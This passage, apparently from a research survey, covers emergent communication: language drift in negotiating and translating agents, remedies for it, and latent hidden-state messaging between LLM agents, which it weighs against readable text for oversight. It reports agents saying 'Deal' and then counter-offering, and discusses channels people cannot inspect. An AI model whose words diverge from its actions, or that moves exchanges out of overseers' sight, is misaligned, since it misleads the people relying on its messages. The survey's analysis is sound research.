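Members of larger groups drew less like one another, but drawings from separate groups were more alike when the groups were larger. To find out what the groups were converging on, Kim trained another set of senders on the perceptual loss alone, with no game to play, and used their sketches as references. Larger groups' drawings were closer to these references, both pixel by pixel and in a learned summary of the pictures.

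Agents whose drawings were closer to the references also did better with strangers, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 in strength. Kim takes this as evidence that resemblance makes the drawings understandable. But the calculation combines agents from groups of all sizes, and both resemblance and success rise with group size. Anything else that changes with group size could produce the same correlation. Varying resemblance while holding group size constant would separate the effect of resemblance from the effects of group size.

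Kim thought even the largest groups' sketches still looked highly abstract, and expects that making them readable to people will require additional mechanisms. This judgement comes from inspecting the drawings rather than testing them with human viewers, but nothing in the results contradicts it.

Although the agents have never been paired before, they have the same kind of network, learn from the same pictures and play the same game. Only the random elements of their training differ. A cluster of lines in one corner could therefore work for every network of this design without resembling anything a person would recognise. Pairing agents that have different kinds of vision network, trained on different photographs, would be a harder test and probably a better guide to whether people could understand the drawings.

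Kim's agents also gain nothing by drawing fewer lines. Qiu and colleagues' agents are penalized for every step, but each has only one partner. Neither experiment tests whether a large group would keep its drawings readable if every stroke were penalized. The human results give some reason for optimism, since the groups of eight simplified their drawings about as much as the pairs did, and newcomers still understood the groups' drawings better. But those people began with pictures that any viewer could interpret, whereas Kim's agents had to develop their drawings from nothing.

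## Keeping learned words tied to human language

A sender that uses English has an advantage over one that draws, because researchers can first train it on human sentences, so people can read its messages from the start. But its words can lose their ordinary meanings when researchers train it further for success at a task, a problem known as language drift. The game loss does nothing to prevent this, because it stays the same if both agents begin to use "hat" for books.

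Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, distinguish three kinds of language drift. Structural drift degrades grammar, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Semantic drift changes what words mean. In functional drift, words no longer match actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then makes another.

### Haggling over books and hats

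In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, and neither scored anything if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised by trial and error. Updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", which is what one would expect when two agents adapt to each other and only the deal counts. The researchers therefore updated only one agent and kept its partner fixed, then tested the agents with people. The paper mentions no shutdown, although a popular story says Facebook shut down two negotiating programs because they had invented a secret language.

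Lewis and colleagues also mixed human examples into the practice, making one update on human dialogues after every four updates for negotiating success. This kept the drift small. The agent's predictions of each word in a human message were about as uncertain as a choice among 5.5 equally likely words before practice and 5.9 afterwards.

Practice raised the agent's average score against the fixed partner from 5.4 points out of 10 to 7.1. Against people, it scored 4.3, slightly below the 4.7 scored by an agent trained only to imitate. People walked away from more negotiations with the practised agent, partly because it tended to rephrase the same demand, which worked better on the fixed partner than on people. A fixed partner can help keep an agent's words tied to human language, but the agent may still learn habits that work poorly with anyone else.

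Some words also became less reliable. The strongest agents, which simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, sometimes began with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this from the human dialogues, where these words usually come just before the end. Each sentence was ordinary English, but a person who took "Deal" literally would not have expected a counter-offer.

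### An English message between French and German

To measure drift, researchers need to know what the message should have been. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) makes this possible with a translation game. The sender reads a French picture caption and writes an English message. The receiver sees only the English and translates it into German. The reward depends only on the German, but every caption has a human-written English version that researchers can compare with the message.

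Both agents first learned translation from a collection of talks, then trained together on captions. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. The results after joint training are averages over three runs.

| Training on captions | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
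| Receiver only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With image term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With language-model term | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both terms | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the task reward alone, the German improved by eight points while the English lost more than half its score. In one message, "an old man wearing a black jacket" became "a old teaching black watching on the", followed by "table" six times. The receiver still correctly wrote about an older man. One sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the agents had settled on this meaning themselves, as players in a signalling game settle on one of several equally good codes.

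Freezing the sender would prevent all of this, but the German then reached only 22.4.

### Mixing in human examples

The mixture that Lewis and colleagues used can also be written as a single loss:

total loss = task loss + α × loss on human examples

Here α is an interpretability weight. Lu and colleagues tried three values in their own version of the translation game. With α at 0.1, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Raising α to 1 stopped the drift and barely changed the German improvement, which was about 11.7 points. Raising it to 5 also prevented drift but reduced the improvement to 9 points. Mihai and Hare's perceptual loss also did little harm to performance at a weight of 1, although the weights aren't comparable because the losses have different scales.

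If the human examples are few, poor or only loosely related to the task, the sender has to imitate sentences that don't help it much. In this game, the examples came from talks, while the task used captions. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, also found that training with such a mixture can collapse at a late stage.

### Why fluent words can still change meaning

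Another remedy is to penalise sentences that a language model finds unlikely. Lee and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary English and added its judgement to the sender's reward:

reward = ln p(correct German | message) + β × ln p(message)

The first probability comes from the receiver and the second from the language model. Garbled messages such as "table table table" are very improbable in English, so the sender loses reward for them. The English score rose from 12.4 to 21.6 with a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, and to about 25 with one trained on picture captions, which resemble the messages more closely.

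But the second term depends only on the message, not on the French caption. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that has to describe two elephants and a lion. It could send "Democracy is a political system", which is good English, and the message would work if the receiver had learned to translate it as a description of those animals. Swapping two common words throughout the code, such as "dog" and "boy", would change the language model's score only where one of them is unlikely in its new context.

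The agents' vocabulary shows a milder version of this. Lee and colleagues checked how often the sender used a word that appeared in the human translation. The language-model term raised the figure for words such as "a" and "the" from 57% to 72%, but lowered it for adjectives from 32% to 21%. The sender also filled its messages with quotation marks, which are common in the texts the language model learned from but rare in captions. The messages became more fluent but conveyed fewer of the details a reader would want.

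### Tying words to images

Lee and colleagues therefore added a third term, which measures how well the message matches the picture that the caption describes. A network trained to match pictures with captions computes this term, which is needed only during training. The agents never see the picture. Like the perceptual loss for sketches, the term uses a pretrained network to compare the message with what it should describe.

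With both terms, the sender used the expected adjective 33% of the time, and verbs also recovered, from 18% to 26%. The researchers found no substitutions like "punk" for "child". The image term alone raised the English score by less than two points and left the messages ungrammatical.

How much the pictures add to a good language model is less certain. They raised the English score by one to two points with each of the four language models that Lee and colleagues tried. In the version shown in the table, the gain is only about one and a half standard errors. The difference was significant for all four in the researchers' own test, but that test compared sentences from a single training run of each kind, so it doesn't account for variation between runs. A real benefit is still likely because the score rose with all four models.

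The German translations also improved when the researchers added these terms, so in this case making the messages more readable did not lower task success. Lee and colleagues suggest that the terms narrow the search to a more stable set of messages. The receiver had also learned to translate ordinary English before the game began, so it could use more of what it had learned if the sender kept to English.

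Pictures can't tie every word to its human meaning. A caption-matching network can tell a child from a dog, but it is little help with "perhaps" or "promise". Even in a game about objects, a reward for better grounding may not be enough to prevent drift. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, an early example from 2017, reports that an adjusted reward made the agents' dialogue more interpretable, but drift remained the method's major problem.

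### Learning from a briefly trained copy

Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, needs no human examples after the initial training. It repeats five steps:

1. Copy the current sender and receiver.
2. Train the two copies together on the task for a short time. The copied sender is now the teacher.
3. Have the teacher write messages for a set of captions.
4. Train the original sender, the student, to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps.
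5. Train the original receiver to understand the student, then start again.

Limited imitation tends to filter out the teacher's new quirks. The student easily picks up a regular pattern, such as putting "a" before a noun, because it occurs in many of the teacher's messages. It is less likely to learn a quirk that the teacher has just acquired, which may occur in only a few. In most rounds, a pretrained language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. In a toy version of the game, short periods of step 2 interrupted the agents' progress on the task, while long ones produced teachers whose language had already drifted.

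In the translation game, Lu and colleagues ran each method five times. Training for the task alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German by 12.6 points and kept the English at its original level. None of the three values of α achieved as good a combination, although α at 5 gave slightly better English.

The procedure protects the English only while it is in use. When the researchers stopped it partway and continued with ordinary training, the English quickly got worse while the German kept improving. Rare words also remained a problem. In their second paper, Lu and colleagues found that the method makes the agents worse at predicting human text, and they combined it with human examples to reduce the weaknesses of both.

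No people took part in these translation experiments. The scores compare messages with human translations. This tests meaning better than fluency alone does, but a sentence can share most of its words with the correct translation and still name the wrong animal. The agents were small networks by today's standards, so the exact weights are unlikely to carry over to current language models.

*Curing Semantic Drift* (2025) addresses a related problem by checking words as a model writes them, rather than during training. Models that describe pictures can become less accurate as they write because they rely too heavily on the words they have already written. Words that fit the picture are often still among the model's top candidates, so the method compares the candidates with the picture at each step and adjusts their scores. This reduced invented details in several models without retraining.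 This is a different kind of drift, because the words keep their meanings but the description becomes false. A similar check might catch a sender that writes "punk" for a picture of a child, but the paper doesn't show this, and its setup has no receiver with a private code.

### Three weights

Some agents start without any human words, so there is no English to preserve. In 2022, Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, asked whether general pressures on communication would make such agents' codes more like human vocabularies. Their agents maximise

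λᵤ × utility − λᵢ × misunderstanding − λ꜀ × complexity

Utility is the average reward for the task. To measure misunderstanding, the researchers add a network that receives only the message and tries to reconstruct what the sender saw. In practice, they use the squared distance between the reconstruction and what the sender saw, and a smaller distance means a more informative message.

Complexity is again the number of bits the signals carry. Suppose there are 330 equally common colours. One word for all of them carries 0 bits, two words that each cover half carry 1 bit, and a separate word for every colour carries about 8.4 bits.

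As with the inattentive driver, the most useful signals for a task aren't always the most informative. The table shows what happened when Tucker and colleagues changed the weights.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Only utility counts | A narrow range of codes, unlike most human colour vocabularies |
| Higher weight on informativeness | Faster learning and greater success at the task |
| Higher weight on complexity | Fewer signals, each with a broader meaning |

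The second result comes from a game in which the sender sees a location and the receiver has to go there. The third result also appeared in this game. The sender always had 100 signals available but used fewer of them as the weight on complexity increased.

Tucker and colleagues compared the codes with human words using a survey of colour naming in 110 languages. They trained agents to communicate about the survey's 330 colours at many levels of complexity, then matched each language with the most similar code. The average difference was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.42 for agents trained on utility alone. Part of this gap arises because the first set of agents produced codes across the full range of complexity, while the second produced only a narrow range. The researchers argue that this range matters, since human languages also vary widely in how finely they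 divide colours.

These agents had some human help, because their input described colours in a format designed to match human perception, and the colours came up with frequencies estimated from human data. More importantly, the comparison covers only where the boundaries between words lie. An agent may use signal 17 for exactly the colours an English speaker calls red, but a person would still need a glossary to know that. The glossary would be short and easy to learn, because each signal would have a close equivalent in a human language.

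A glossary of this kind also has a limit. In *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, Tucker et al. (2022) translated between English and the agents' signals, and paired simulated English speakers with trained receivers. More complex codes made the pairs more successful, but only up to the complexity of English. Beyond that point, the agents' code could presumably make distinctions that the English words didn't.

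### Long messages for common things

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents would develop the same pattern. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 things, the most common of which came up 13% of the time. It could use messages of up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, including a symbol that ended the message.

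The agents succeeded with almost every input, but they gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, which is the opposite of what people do. The table shows average lengths, weighted by how often each input or word occurs.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.3 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Agents with a length cost | 7.2 |
| Agents without a length cost | 29.4 |

The sender faced no penalty for long messages, and these were apparently easier for the receiver to tell apart. Even before training, the receiver's network responded more distinctly to long messages than to shorter ones. Untrained senders did not favor longer messages, so the preference for them came from training with the receiver.

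Chaabouni and colleagues then added a length penalty to the game loss, equal to α times the number of symbols. With α at 0.5, the most frequent things got the shortest messages. The penalty made training slower and less reliable, and in one version of the game, the agents didn't learn to communicate at all when α was above 1. A length penalty therefore has to be large enough to shorten messages but small enough for the agents to find a working code first.

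The shorter code was no easier to understand without a glossary, since its symbols were as arbitrary as before. As with drawings, a budget helps more when something else already ties the message to what people know. In the translation game, where the agents began with English, Lu and colleagues found that capping the length of the message slowed the drift, and its BLEU score fell by 6.0 points instead of 10.2.

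### How often to speak to a human partner

Researchers can also limit how often agents send messages. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) tested this with people and is one of the few studies of learned symbols that don't rely on programs to judge readability.

Their first experiment was about the symbols themselves. A parent had to find a lost child on a grid, and the child could help by sending one numbered token. The agents had learned nine tokens, and tokens with similar internal representations tended to stand for nearby places. Half of the 76 participants saw these tokens arranged on screen by that similarity. The other half used tokens without this structure, which the researchers placed in the same layout but assigned at random. Each person played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child.

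When a person played the child, the agent found them in an average of 13.1 steps with the structured tokens and 14.5 with the others. When the person played the parent and had to read the agent's token, there was no significant difference. So the structure helped people send messages, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped people understand them. Karten and colleagues suggest that people who receive an unhelpful token keep searching anyway, which would hide some of the benefit. People made decisions faster with practice, but their teams' results didn't visibly improve.

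The second experiment tested the speaking budget. Each of 126 people drove a car through a junction where the other cars were invisible and controlled by agents. Training had adjusted the agents' reward to keep them near a set budget, so they learned to send messages about 30% of the time, 50% of the time or at every step. The first row below shows how the agents performed without people at a similar junction.

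| | 30% | 50% | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, agents only | 93.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Success, human driver | 79.1% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Human reaction time | 1.16 seconds | 0.98 seconds | 1.12 seconds |

Agents did slightly better with more messages, but people did better with fewer, so without people in the tests, the researchers might have concluded that limiting messages always hurts performance. The difference between 50% and constant messages is about 2.6 standard errors if all 2,408 trials are treated as independent, but the evidence is weaker than that because each person drove up to 20 times. Reaction times were shortest at 50%, which supports the idea that a moderate flow of messages is easiest to handle. At 30%, people reacted no faster than they did with constant messages.

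A program translated each of the agents' messages into warning triangles on a map, which showed drivers where other cars were likely to be. The drivers never saw the symbols themselves. Karten and colleagues designed it this way so that people wouldn't need time to learn the code and the test could focus on how often the agents sent messages. The program could translate the messages because the researchers had already worked out what the symbols meant by comparing them with the positions of the cars that sent them. This is practical when a message describes something simple, like a position on a road, and the code stays the same after the researchers have translated it.

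## Language-model agents: the price of exchanging text instead of internal states

Agents built on large language models can write to each other in ordinary language from the start because the models have already learned from human text. Researchers had to work to make sketches readable, but these messages start out readable and could become unreadable in two ways. First, researchers could replace the text with something faster. A language model calculates with lists of numbers and turns them into words only at the last step, so agents could exchange the numbers instead. Any accuracy or speed that agents would gain from these hidden-state messages is what they give up by using text that people can read. Second, further training could cause language drift, as it did in small translation agents.

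### Three places to tap into a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. A token's list at any layer is its activation, or hidden state. From the last hidden state, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At every layer, it also computes two more lists for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache to use when processing later tokens.

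Exchanging text is slow because the sender has to run the model once for every token it writes, and the receiver then has to process the same tokens, as *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this reliance on text the "language bottleneck".

Text also hides the sender's uncertainty. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, give an example in which a model wrote "9" when the right digit was "6". The model had given "6" some probability too, but the other agents saw only the "9". Their method, CIPHER, sends an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

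message vector = Σ pᵢ × eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. The agents answer a question, receive each other's vectors and revise their answers. Each vector takes the place of one token, so the messages are no shorter.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, take the message from an earlier point in the calculation. A model's activations around the middle layers often hold facts that it later drops because they don't help to predict the next word. Ramesh and Li run agents A and B on their own prompts as far as layer 26, then replace B's activation for its last token with A's. That activation, a single list of numbers, is the whole message. B then continues and writes the answer.

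In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), agents pass on the KV cache. The system, LatentMAS, can use four copies of one model as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. It doesn't choose a token. LatentMAS multiplies its last hidden state by a fixed matrix, which makes the result resemble an embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input.
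3. The planner repeats this, typically 40 to 80 times. The researchers call the results "latent thoughts".
4. LatentMAS places the planner's entire cache, which covers both its prompt and its thoughts, in front of the critic's.
5. The critic and refiner do the same in turn, and the solver writes the answer in words.

This needs no training, but the agents must be copies of the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which also joins caches, has the same restriction. Different models organise their internal numbers differently, much as separately trained agents develop different codes.

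In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), two different models read the same question. A third network, the fuser, converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and adds the result to the receiver's cache at selected layers. The researchers train only the fuser.

Later systems vary these designs. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) sends last-layer hidden states through a trained adapter. *LatCom* (2026) shortens the cache by keeping only the prompt tokens that receive the most attention.

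### The reported gains

The tasks were mostly mathematics problems and exam questions. LatentMAS also wrote code, and Ramesh and Li added two signalling games.

| Method | Models | Text baseline | Accuracy against text | Cost against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | LLaMA-2-70B and four others | The same debate in words | 0.5–5.0% better | No saving |
| Ramesh and Li | 1 to 70 billion weights | Two-round debate, or one message in the games | Up to 27.0% better | Less than a quarter of the computation |
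| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, three senders | Sender writes an analysis | 3.1–5.4 points better | 1.5–14.4 times faster |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama, 3 to 14 billion weights | The same agents in words | 2.8–4.6% better on average | About 4 times faster, 71–84% fewer tokens |

Some of these accuracy gains are smaller than they look. Pham and colleagues tested three of their five tasks on only 200 questions each, so a gain of half a percentage point is one more correct answer. LatentMAS's headline gain of 14.6% is over a single model, not over agents that exchange text. Zou and colleagues list 24 comparisons with text for the four-agent chain, and the average gain across them is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.8% they report seems to be a relative increase. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Qwen3-8B solved one more problem, which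 raised its score from 53.3% to 56.7%.

The savings are much more consistent. In the same comparisons, LatentMAS was about two to seven times faster than text. Zou and colleagues also calculate that a latent thought can be 235.7 times more efficient than text for their smallest Qwen3 model, but this theoretical figure depends on an assumption about how hidden states encode meaning. When measured, LatentMAS used three to six times fewer tokens.

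### How good was the text?

A weak text baseline exaggerates how much performance agents lose by exchanging readable messages. In one of Ramesh and Li's games, model A reads a sentence saying that a person is at a certain landmark, and model B has to name the country. A could copy the sentence, which would give B the same information as a single model that sees both prompts. Passing an activation came close to that single model's score, but A's written messages did worse. The difference therefore comes from how well A wrote its message.

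The comparison in *Cache-to-Cache* has a different weakness. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples but did not train the text agents to work together. The fuser has 478 million weights, nearly as many as the receiver. The next table shows average results on four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
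| Receiver with text from the sender, no training | 42.6% |
| Fuser with the receiver's own model as sender | 46.4% |
| Fuser with the other model as sender | 48.0% |

The fuser scored 3.8 points higher than text even when the sender and receiver were the same model. Using a different model as the sender added only another 1.5 points. Most of the advantage over text may therefore come from training a large extra network rather than from the information passed between models. The largest speed gain, 14.4 times, was also measured with a sender that often failed to follow its instructions and wrote far too much.

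Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *HyLaT* by training text agents and hidden-state agents on the same data. Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B debated 300 questions from each of eight benchmarks. In their proposed hybrid version, each agent sends six hidden-state vectors instead of its reasoning, then states its conclusion in words.

| Messages | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
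|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no training | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 seconds |
| Text, trained | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 seconds |
| Hidden states, trained | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 seconds |
| Hybrid, trained | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 seconds |

The hybrid seems to score eight points higher than untrained text. It scores about half a point lower than trained text, which is well within the range of chance. In this experiment, using readable text did not reduce accuracy once the text was trained, but it took almost four times as long as the hybrid and eight times as long as hidden states. The model is very small, and these ratios may differ for the much larger models now in use.

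Mou and colleagues also reran CIPHER without training. It averaged 49.8%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary text, so the earlier gain nearly vanished. Their version of LatentMAS scored 38.1%, below a single agent's 46.2%, but they had to adapt it to a debate and warn that this may understate its performance. *J-Comm* (2026), which introduces a newer hidden-state method, reports another rerun in which LatentMAS solved 61.7% of AIME problems with two Qwen3-4B agents but only 51.7% with the larger Qwen3-8B. This drop suggests that LatentMAS is sensitive to how researchers set it up.

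### Sending the wrong message on purpose

Even a real gain doesn't prove that the receiver used the message's content. Lowe and colleagues had made this point about small agents. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tests it in language models by running LatentMAS but giving the receiver the sender's message about a different question. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a message about the same problem raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, and a message about another problem raised it by 8.3. With Qwen3-8B and 40 problems, the gains were 10 and 8.1 points. The samples are small, and on school mathematics the pattern differed between the two models, but much of the benefit evidently didn't depend on the message's content.

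Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger test, with 500 questions in each of five runs. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either the right cache or another question's. Across seven tests with Qwen3 models, the right cache added at most 1.5 points. On medical exam questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for another question's lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needs a normal cache in that position, and it hardly matters which question the cache came from.

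This is probably because the receiver also sees the question and can answer it without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed a task that the receiver can't do alone. The sender reads a list of four invented names, each with an invented code word. The receiver sees one code word and has to pick the matching name, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers tested three systems, including KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some of the layers.

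| System | Right message | Another example's message | Facts given in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS (Qwen3-8B) | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| KVComm, 11 of 36 layers | 31.6% | 22.6% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0% | 22.7% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS can clearly transmit facts. When given the wrong message, it scored below chance because the receiver often followed the wrong list. But its cache includes the sender's prompt, so the receiver may have read the name from that prompt without using the latent thoughts.

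Text worked as well as LatentMAS and far better than the other two systems. The researchers put the facts directly into the receiver's prompt, so the last column doesn't measure how well a sender would have written them down. Cache-to-Cache is also normally used when both models read the same material, which wasn't the case in this test, and Cheng and colleagues don't conclude that its benchmark gains are spurious. But its failure here is consistent with the earlier result that the fuser helps even without a second model.

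*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to models with a different design, which revise a whole passage over several steps. It keeps each agent's draft separate so that researchers can replace a message without changing anything else.

### Translating the numbers back into words

If people could translate hidden-state messages reliably, agents could have the speed and people could still read the exchange. CIPHER's translation replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, which is why Pham and colleagues call the messages interpretable. But this discards the information about other likely tokens that CIPHER was meant to preserve. If a model gives "9" a probability of 55% and "6" a probability of 45%, the weighted average of their embeddings will probably lie nearest to "9". The reader then sees only "9", while the receiver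 may also use the part of the vector that came from "6".

Zou and colleagues compared latent thoughts with the embeddings of written answers to 300 medical questions, and found that they occupy nearly the same region. Because this compares the two collections as a whole, it doesn't show that a particular thought means the same as a particular sentence. LatentMAS also has a "debug mode" that converts an agent's thoughts into text, and the paper includes a case study of agents interpreting their own thoughts.

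A fluent translation of this kind could still be wrong. The model that writes it has usually seen the question, so it can produce sensible reasoning even if the hidden message contained none. Researchers could check for this with Cheng and colleagues' invented code words, which nobody could guess, by giving the translator a cache from one list and a question about another. A translation that describes the list in the cache got its content from the message, while one that describes whatever would suit the question was made up.

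A translation could pass that check and still leave something out. Researchers could test for this by sending the receiver the translation instead of the hidden message and checking whether it gives the same answer to each question, including the ones it gets wrong. Matching answers would suggest that the translation had kept what mattered for the task. It would then be unclear why the agents needed the hidden message, except perhaps to save time.

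The text in Mou and colleagues' hybrid is not a translation of the hidden part. It gives each agent's conclusion, while the reasoning stays in the vectors. They train the model on three terms:

loss = α × answer loss + β × written-reasoning loss + γ × alignment loss

The answer loss rewards the model for reaching the right conclusion after the hidden vectors. The written-reasoning loss keeps the model able to explain itself in full sentences. The alignment loss compares the network's internal state just before the conclusion, once after hidden vectors and once after written reasoning, and penalises the difference. It is similar in form to the perceptual loss, but it compares one internal state with another, so a low value doesn't mean that a person could read the vectors. If someone asked the model to write out its reasoning afterwards, the explanation could differ from what the vectors had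 contributed.

### When the words themselves come under pressure

Agents that keep using text can also be trained together or instructed to write less. Mou and colleagues' trained text agents used 60% fewer tokens than untrained ones and were more accurate. They learned by imitating written examples, including debates the researchers simulated with GPT-5, so the training favoured ordinary sentences. The same study tested EcoLANG, a method that selects rules for concise communication and adds them to the agents' instructions. It cut token use by 23% and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

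Fu, Xiao and Skoglund (2026), in *SkillCom*, put a strict budget on text. Their system splits a document into short pieces and gives each a score:

score = αᵣ × relevance + αₛ × importance + α_g × robustness − α꜀ × length

It sends the highest-scoring pieces that fit the budget, which was four pieces and 48 tokens for one task. On 100 questions that each required combining several facts, the best version sent 6.8 tokens on average and got 56% of the answers exactly right. A system that compressed the document into one block sent 24 tokens and got 42%. The simulated channel lost any block or piece that contained an error, so part of the advantage came from sending separate pieces. Sending too few tokens reduced accuracy when the task was to keep track of a customer's requests. A version that sent 5.4 tokens got everything right in 1% of cases, compared with 8% for one that sent 15.9.

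An outsider may understand little of a seven-token message even if it consists of real words, like the drawings that only Fan and colleagues' intended viewers could identify. *SkillCom* reports no test with human readers, and *HyLaT* reports none in its main results.

These experiments also lack the conditions that caused drift in smaller agents, where two agents adapted to each other with task success as the only reward. *SkillCom* only prompts a fixed model, and Mou and colleagues' agents imitate written text. The results show that text can become much shorter without becoming less useful, but not that its words would keep their meanings if the agents were trained on task success alone. Until someone tests this with large models and human readers, I would assume that drift is still possible and keep human examples in the training.

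### Should agents have to write in words?

Researchers who regard text as a needless bottleneck have a reasonable case. Pham and colleagues write that "we do not necessarily need to understand the intermediate debates" among models. Fu and colleagues add that language is often ambiguous. In their example, a programming agent's written instruction leads a writing agent to put a paragraph in the wrong place. They also suggest that exchanging caches could protect privacy by exposing less text. Exchanging internal states also saves time, which matters to anyone who runs many agents.

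The case for natural-language channels is that people can inspect them. They can search the record, quote from it, correct a false statement and compare what an agent wrote with what it did. Mou and colleagues say that opaque messages are unsuitable where people need to see the intermediate steps, as in social simulations. Cheng and colleagues point out that passing caches leaves no transcript that people can read directly and generally requires both agents to use compatible models. Text works between models from different developers, and a person can take over from either agent.

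A hidden exchange between agents may do little harm when people can check the result without reading the discussion, for example when the agents write a program that has reliable tests. It is a greater problem when nobody can easily verify the answer, or when the agents take actions along the way. People can then learn little from the final answer about a mistaken assumption that one agent passed to another.

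Cheng and colleagues advise developers to use hidden-state messages where the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. This makes sense for performance, because the message has little effect in other exchanges. But these are the exchanges people have most reason to read, because the message determines the answer. In the test with invented names, words were enough for a nearly perfect score. On this evidence, I think text is the better choice for such exchanges unless the delay is unacceptable. I also think a hybrid that puts only the conclusion in words would be a poor substitute where people need to know the reasons.

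Requiring text would not guarantee that anyone understood the agents. Someone would have to read the messages, and even then the reader could be misled. Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents wrote "Deal" before making a counter-offer, and a written explanation can omit what led to a decision.
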